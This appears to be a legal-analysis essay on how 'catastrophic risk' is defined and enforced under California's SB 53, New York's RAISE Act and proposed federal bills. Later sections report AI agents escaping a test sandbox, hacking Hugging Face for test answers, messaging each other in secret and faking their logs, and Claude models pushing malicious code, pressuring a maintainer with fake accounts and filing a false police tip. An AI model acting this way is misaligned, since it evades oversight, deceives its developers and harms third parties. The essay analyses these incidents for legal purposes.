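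The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle to getting a court order than the numerical thresholds. A model that can teach novices to make a pathogen creates a foreseeable danger, but the government could rarely show before the model's release that a particular attack was close. A judge who read the word strictly might therefore refuse an order before release, when it would do the most good, and grant one only after attackers had the model.

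Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) argued that the power to halt frontier models would be almost impossible to use, because no publicly disclosed AI accident had reached the threshold. This doesn't quite follow, because the draft concerns the harm a model might do, and a minor accident could reveal a risk of a far larger one. But a court would want convincing evidence of the larger risk, and past accidents would provide little.

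Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, described further hurdles. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would hear about that danger anyway, since Commerce would have to prove it, but a developer's lawyers could use the omission to argue against an order.

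Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. But they could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Evaluators with that incentive would tend to read "foreseeable and imminent" narrowly, so Commerce might never hear about borderline cases.

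*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics. Cimino said that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that the threshold did not absolve companies of liability or replace the government's national security powers and export controls. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that officials never do. He wrote that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

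His point about liability distinguishes the draft from SB 3444, under which crossing the threshold would itself remove liability. His appeal to California law is weaker, because legislators there chose the numbers for a disclosure law, and a threshold that is tolerable for requiring a report may be much too high for triggering an emergency power. Cimino made a firmer promise about preemption. Anthropic said it would rewrite the preemption wording because it was "not precise enough".

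Cimino had compared the procedure to emergency rules on workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz thought this missed the main problem, that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterward. He noted that officials had in effect already done this to Anthropic's model Fable 5, in an improvised way he considered damaging, and he wanted a formal procedure with a quick challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. The risk is that a hostile administration could suspend a competitor's model for 45 days on thin evidence, which might be long enough to ruin a product launch.

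### Senator Cantwell's framework and other Senate plans

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October 2026. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat released a draft bill the same day that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. If Congress combined the two ideas by letting victims sue specifically over catastrophic harms, a broad definition would again burden developers, the opposite of its effect in SB 3444.

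A court could not apply Cantwell's framework without a statutory definition. Her earlier comments suggest which dangers she has in mind. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she called for the national laboratories and government experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security to lead the testing of frontier models. Those subjects overlap heavily with the state lists, but it is unclear from her comments whether she would keep California's numerical thresholds or count a cyberattack only if the model acted alone.

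Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have also been working on a bill. Semafor quoted Cruz as saying it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the final text is that narrow, it will leave out chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, all of which are on California's list.

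## How regulators, developers and courts settle disputed words

No court appears to have ruled yet on what "catastrophic risk" means. Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, employees of AI companies have done most of the interpreting, because they decide what to test for and what to report. A few state officials read what the companies send them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company, which led one of those officials to say publicly whether the law covered the attack.

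### How developers translate the definition

A large developer cannot count casualties or property losses before it releases a model, so in its published framework it has to turn the legal definition into something its staff can test, such as whether the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if these mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, they are 40 times SB 53's casualty threshold and 200 times its property threshold. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI applied these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI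 that improves itself. It left nuclear and radiological weapons for further research, although both are on SB 53's list.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy based their weapons threshold on whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons, rather than on a casualty count. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said the older policy would remain voluntary. Separating the documents probably makes promises in the voluntary policy harder to enforce under SB 53.

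The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to harm at a "severe scale" without giving a number. It also covered harmful manipulation, which isn't on SB 53's list.

### Whether a higher private threshold complies

A model that could help someone kill 300 people, but could not plausibly help anyone kill thousands, may pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without being able to cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

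A developer with OpenAI's threshold could argue that the act lets it choose its own threshold. A California Assembly analysis supports this argument, stating that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could comply by openly describing a method that covers only the largest disasters.

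The state would reply that the developer may choose the threshold but not what it measures. In AGORA's copy of the act, the thresholds must serve "to identify and assess" whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, a term with a fixed meaning. A test that cannot detect a danger to 300 people does not serve that purpose. The state's reading seems better, because otherwise a developer could set its threshold at a million deaths and never have to assess anything.

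The gap may matter less in practice than it appears to. If a company tests whether a novice can make a known pathogen with its model's help, the test gives the same result whether the pathogen would kill 60 people or 6,000. The gap matters more for cyberattacks, because a model could be able to cause $3 billion in damage long before it could cause hundreds of billions. A developer with a high private threshold could deal with this by adding a lower tier, which the act expressly allows.

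New York may expect slightly more than California. California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's replacement RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A vague reference to severe harm would be harder to defend under New York's wording.

The choice of terms also matters for the honesty rule. A developer probably misleads nobody if it truthfully says its model cannot cause "severe harm" and explains what it means by that term. It could mislead people if it says the model poses no catastrophic risk but has tested only whether the model could cause thousands of deaths.

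Frameworks can also produce disputes about their own wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. California contract law generally resolves ambiguity against the drafter, which here is OpenAI, and although a framework isn't a contract, a judge might favour the same approach. SB 53's good-faith defence would not help OpenAI, because it applies to false statements and not to a failure to follow a framework.

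Most of these disagreements may never reach a court. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom's administration has since recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators agree, developers would have less freedom to decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

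### Which agencies can make rules

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives and reviews incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The Department of Technology reviews some of the law's definitions each year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

The act gives none of them a general power to make rules about what catastrophic risk means. Cal OES can adopt regulations only to let developers follow a federal reporting scheme instead of California's, if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. Its public guidance on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, quotes parts of the act and refers readers to the full text. It does not explain, for example, which injuries are serious.

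Cal OES also has a legal reason to be careful about publishing informal explanations. California's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give public notice and take comments before it applies a general rule interpreting a statute. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), a labour agency had a written policy on when state overtime rules covered workers on boats off the coast. The California Supreme Court held the policy void because the agency had never formally adopted it as a regulation. If Cal OES posted a guide that treated every broken bone as a serious injury, a developer could argue that the guide was void for the same reason. The agency could more safely advise an individual company about its own case.

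New York's equivalent body, an office within the Department of Financial Services, has more discretion because it can adopt rules. When the amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the office could define "serious injury" or say when several thefts with one cause count as a single incident. It could not lower the threshold of more than 50 casualties, because legislators set that number in the statute.

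The office might still be able to get around the threshold for reporting. The act lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency. It could try to use that power to make developers report models that escape without hurting anyone.

A developer might challenge such a rule under *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. Legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on such restrictions, and the court held that the council had overstepped its role by deciding for itself how to balance health against other interests. The AI office would have a stronger case than the council did, because its statute specifically mentions extra reporting. Which penalty would apply is less clear. The attorney general can seek penalties for failing to report incidents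 "as required by" the section that covers the four existing kinds of incident, so the state might have to argue that the new report was a document required under the act as a whole.

Starting in 2028, the New York office must also publish a yearly report with any recommended updates to the law. Those recommendations could cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's required review does not cover.

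In Illinois, the state emergency management agency has a role similar to that of Cal OES. Starting in 2028, independent auditors will also interpret the law. To judge whether a developer followed its framework, an auditor will often have to decide what the framework was supposed to cover, and other auditors may copy that interpretation even though no court has approved it.

*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's early choices will shape for years how it manages AI risks. These choices include which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. That seems right, because companies will build their procedures around the first answers they get, even informal ones. Two of the report's writers have since joined organizations that give or receive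 those answers. One joined Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, joined Anthropic.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, a computer environment with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages and exploited it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, apparently in search of the answers to their test.

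The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported further details from an investigation by METR, a research non-profit. About 1,200 AI agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

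Snow was probably right about three of the four kinds of incident. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and nobody reported either. The attack could count as harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk only if a small harm is enough, and the more natural reading is that a small harm is not enough.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to dismiss. If the agents faked their logs to hide what they were doing from OpenAI, they deceived it in a fairly ordinary sense. The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, and hundreds of agents breaking into another company without instructions is some evidence that a much more damaging attack has become more likely. OpenAI could answer that stealing test answers is far less harmful than causing a billion dollars in damage.

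KQED explained the gap differently, saying that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", but this reads the exclusion too broadly. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when an evaluation is "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The company could argue that switching off safeguards in a hacking test invites models to evade controls, but the state would have the stronger argument.

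Snow answered before METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in late August, which may partly explain his answer. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, was less certain. She said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, and her office later said it was also unclear whether any of the year's incidents, including this one, had met the reporting threshold.

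Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's final text supports him. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways, even if nobody was hurt. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the attack the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

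### A lawsuit on other grounds

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued in November, and the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute.

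Neither the unfair competition law nor public nuisance law requires 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state can also use it against a company that has broken another statute. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort. The state can therefore use these laws to pursue a company over a dangerous incident without first proving catastrophic risk.

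Several of the complaint's allegations involve issues similar to those SB 53 raises. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which matches part of SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material". It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. If a court decides those points, developers and officials will probably cite the decision in disputes over SB 53, even though the legal tests differ.

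The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those incidents injured anyone, SB 53 did not require the company to report any of them as a loss of control.

### How much weight an agency's reading gets

Snow's answer would give a developer little help in court. The leading California decision is *Yamaha Corporation of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha kept musical instruments in a California warehouse and gave some of them away to promote its products. The state's tax board said the company owed tax on the gifts, relying partly on a published summary of opinions by the board's own lawyers.

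The California Supreme Court held that such a summary did not bind the courts. A formal regulation, adopted under a power the legislature has delegated, has nearly the force of a statute. The weight courts give to an agency's opinion about what a statute means depends on the circumstances. They give it more weight if the subject is technical, senior officials considered the opinion carefully, the agency has held the same view for a long time, or it took public comments before adopting it.

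Snow's statement is weak on most of these points. It was a short answer at a hearing about a recent event, and Cal OES did not adopt it through any formal procedure. The agency knows a lot about emergencies, but that gives it no special insight into the phrase "designed to elicit this behavior". Its view also does not bind the attorney general, who decides whether to sue. The statement could still help a company that later failed to report a similar incident. The size of a penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a judge might be lenient with a company that believed what an official had said.

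**Federal law** reached a similar position in 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since 1984, *Chevron* had required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's explanation persuasive, and Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term.

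*Loper Bright* does not govern how state courts treat state agencies, but it would matter if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the commerce secretary suspended a model over a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A court would not have to accept the secretary's reading of those words. It would probably defer more on the facts, such as what a test showed about a model's ability to attack power grids, because *Loper Bright* did not change that kind of deference. The words "without deference" in Anthropic's draft bill could therefore make a difference, because they would let a judge reconsider the government's technical findings as well as its reading of the law.

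New York's courts defer to an agency when a question depends on specialised knowledge, but not when they only need to read the statute and work out what legislators intended. The state's highest court explained this rule in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980). The state's insurance superintendent had read a law on car accidents to limit payments for lost earnings to $800 a month, but the court read it to allow $1,000. The insurance department later became part of the Department of Financial Services, which will implement the RAISE Act.

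Under that approach, courts might defer considerably to the new office on whether a model's help with a pathogen was "expert-level", especially if the office had hired biologists and compared many models. They would defer little on whether 400 thefts are "a single incident".

### Liberal and strict readings

SB 53 provides that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The New York replacement has no matching clause, so judges in the two states could approach the same definition slightly differently.

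A liberal reading helps most with words that have no fixed meaning. It gives the state a reason to treat a coordinated series of thefts as one incident and to read the exclusions narrowly. It cannot change a numerical threshold, so 48 casualties would still not meet a requirement of more than 50. The act's findings also show that legislators wanted both to inform the public about serious dangers and to avoid burdening smaller companies. A developer could argue that a broad reading defeats the second aim.

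A developer would also invoke an older principle that courts should read penalty laws narrowly. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord had cut off a tenant's utilities, and a statute required a penalty of $100 a day, which reached $17,300 after 173 days. The California Supreme Court found this excessive in the circumstances and said it had always read laws with "ever-mounting penalties" narrowly.

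The same court read a law carrying civil penalties more broadly in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996). The attorney general had sued makers of taps that leaked lead into water, under a law against putting toxic chemicals into any "source of drinking water". The manufacturers argued that the phrase meant lakes, rivers and wells, but the court held that it included tap water. It noted that the strict rule applies mainly to criminal laws and that courts generally give a broad reading to civil laws that protect the public.

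*Lungren* is closer to SB 53, which also protects public safety through civil penalties. SB 53 also expressly requires liberal construction, so the state should usually win a close argument over a disclosure duty. *Hale* might matter more if the state sought the maximum penalty for many violations. A company that had failed to report 80 incidents could face $80 million, and a judge who thought the wording unclear might hesitate to impose that much.

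### What deleted drafts suggest

California's courts often look at what legislators removed from a bill. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), an appeals court called the rejection of a specific provision "most persuasive" evidence that the final law does not include it.

The state would struggle to overcome this principle in a case about a human hacker who used a model's advice, because legislators deleted the words "assist in" and the remaining words describe only what a model does by itself. The deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct" from the single-incident rule is weaker evidence, since legislators may have thought "incident" already covered a scheme.

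An earlier draft also would have let the attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. Because they did not let an official change which companies the law covers, a court is unlikely to find that they implicitly gave Cal OES the power to redefine the disasters it covers.

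Judges in New York and Illinois may give California's drafts less weight, since their own legislators did not make those deletions. When one state copies another's statute, courts often presume that it also adopted the original state's judicial decisions on it, but there were apparently none to adopt here. Later California rulings may still persuade judges elsewhere but won't bind them, so courts in the three states could interpret the same sentence differently.

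A bill that Bauer-Kahan introduced in December 2026 could complicate the argument in California. AB 1 would lower the casualty threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those they revealed that year. Courts usually presume that an amendment changes the law, so if AB 1 passes, OpenAI could cite it as evidence that the old text did not require a report about Hugging Face. The state would respond that legislators were clarifying the law. Bauer-Kahan's office has given that response some support by saying that the existing law is unclear on the point.

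### Two incidents involving Claude

Two other events from July 2026 are easier to classify. Both involved Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. This happened during a cybersecurity test in which the model had internet access and some safeguards were off. The institute said that no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often.

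In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the event in October as one of several unintended actions by its models on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

| | Attack on Hugging Face | UK test | Philadelphia tip |
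|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Very likely | Probably | Doubtful |
| Death or injury | None reported | None | None reported |
| Route on SB 53's list | Autonomous cyberattack; evading control | Probably an autonomous cyberattack | Probably none |
| Deception of the developer | Arguably, through faked logs | No sign of it; the model deceived a project maintainer | No sign of it; the model deceived the police |
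| Reportable under SB 53 | Arguable | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

The UK test has many of the features that worried legislators. The model acted on its own and tried to get harmful code into software that other people might use. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the fourth kind of incident covers only deception of the developer, and the fake accounts deceived someone else. Anthropic has to report any critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models, even when someone else is running the model, as the institute was here.

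The test could still affect Anthropic's other duties. If a company learns that its model attacks real people's projects, it has new evidence about the risk of an autonomous cyberattack. If it later ignored this evidence in a published risk assessment, the state could argue that the assessment was misleading.

The Philadelphia case may fail at an earlier step. Haiku models are the smallest Anthropic regularly sells, and Haiku 4.5 may well have taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If so, it is not a frontier model, and SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents involving it. Giving the police false information can be a crime, but it is not one of the four crimes SB 53 lists.

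But suppose detectives had believed the tip and an innocent man had broken his wrist during the arrest. If the model was a frontier model acting outside Anthropic's control, the event could have been a loss of control that caused bodily injury, and one victim would have been enough. Anthropic's duty to report it would then have depended largely on how well the police filtered their messages.

The reporting deadline would not have addressed the complaint about delay. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company that takes two months to notice what its model did can therefore still report on time. Members of the public can also file reports with Cal OES, so the police could have sent one. However, the agency is required to review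 only developers' reports.
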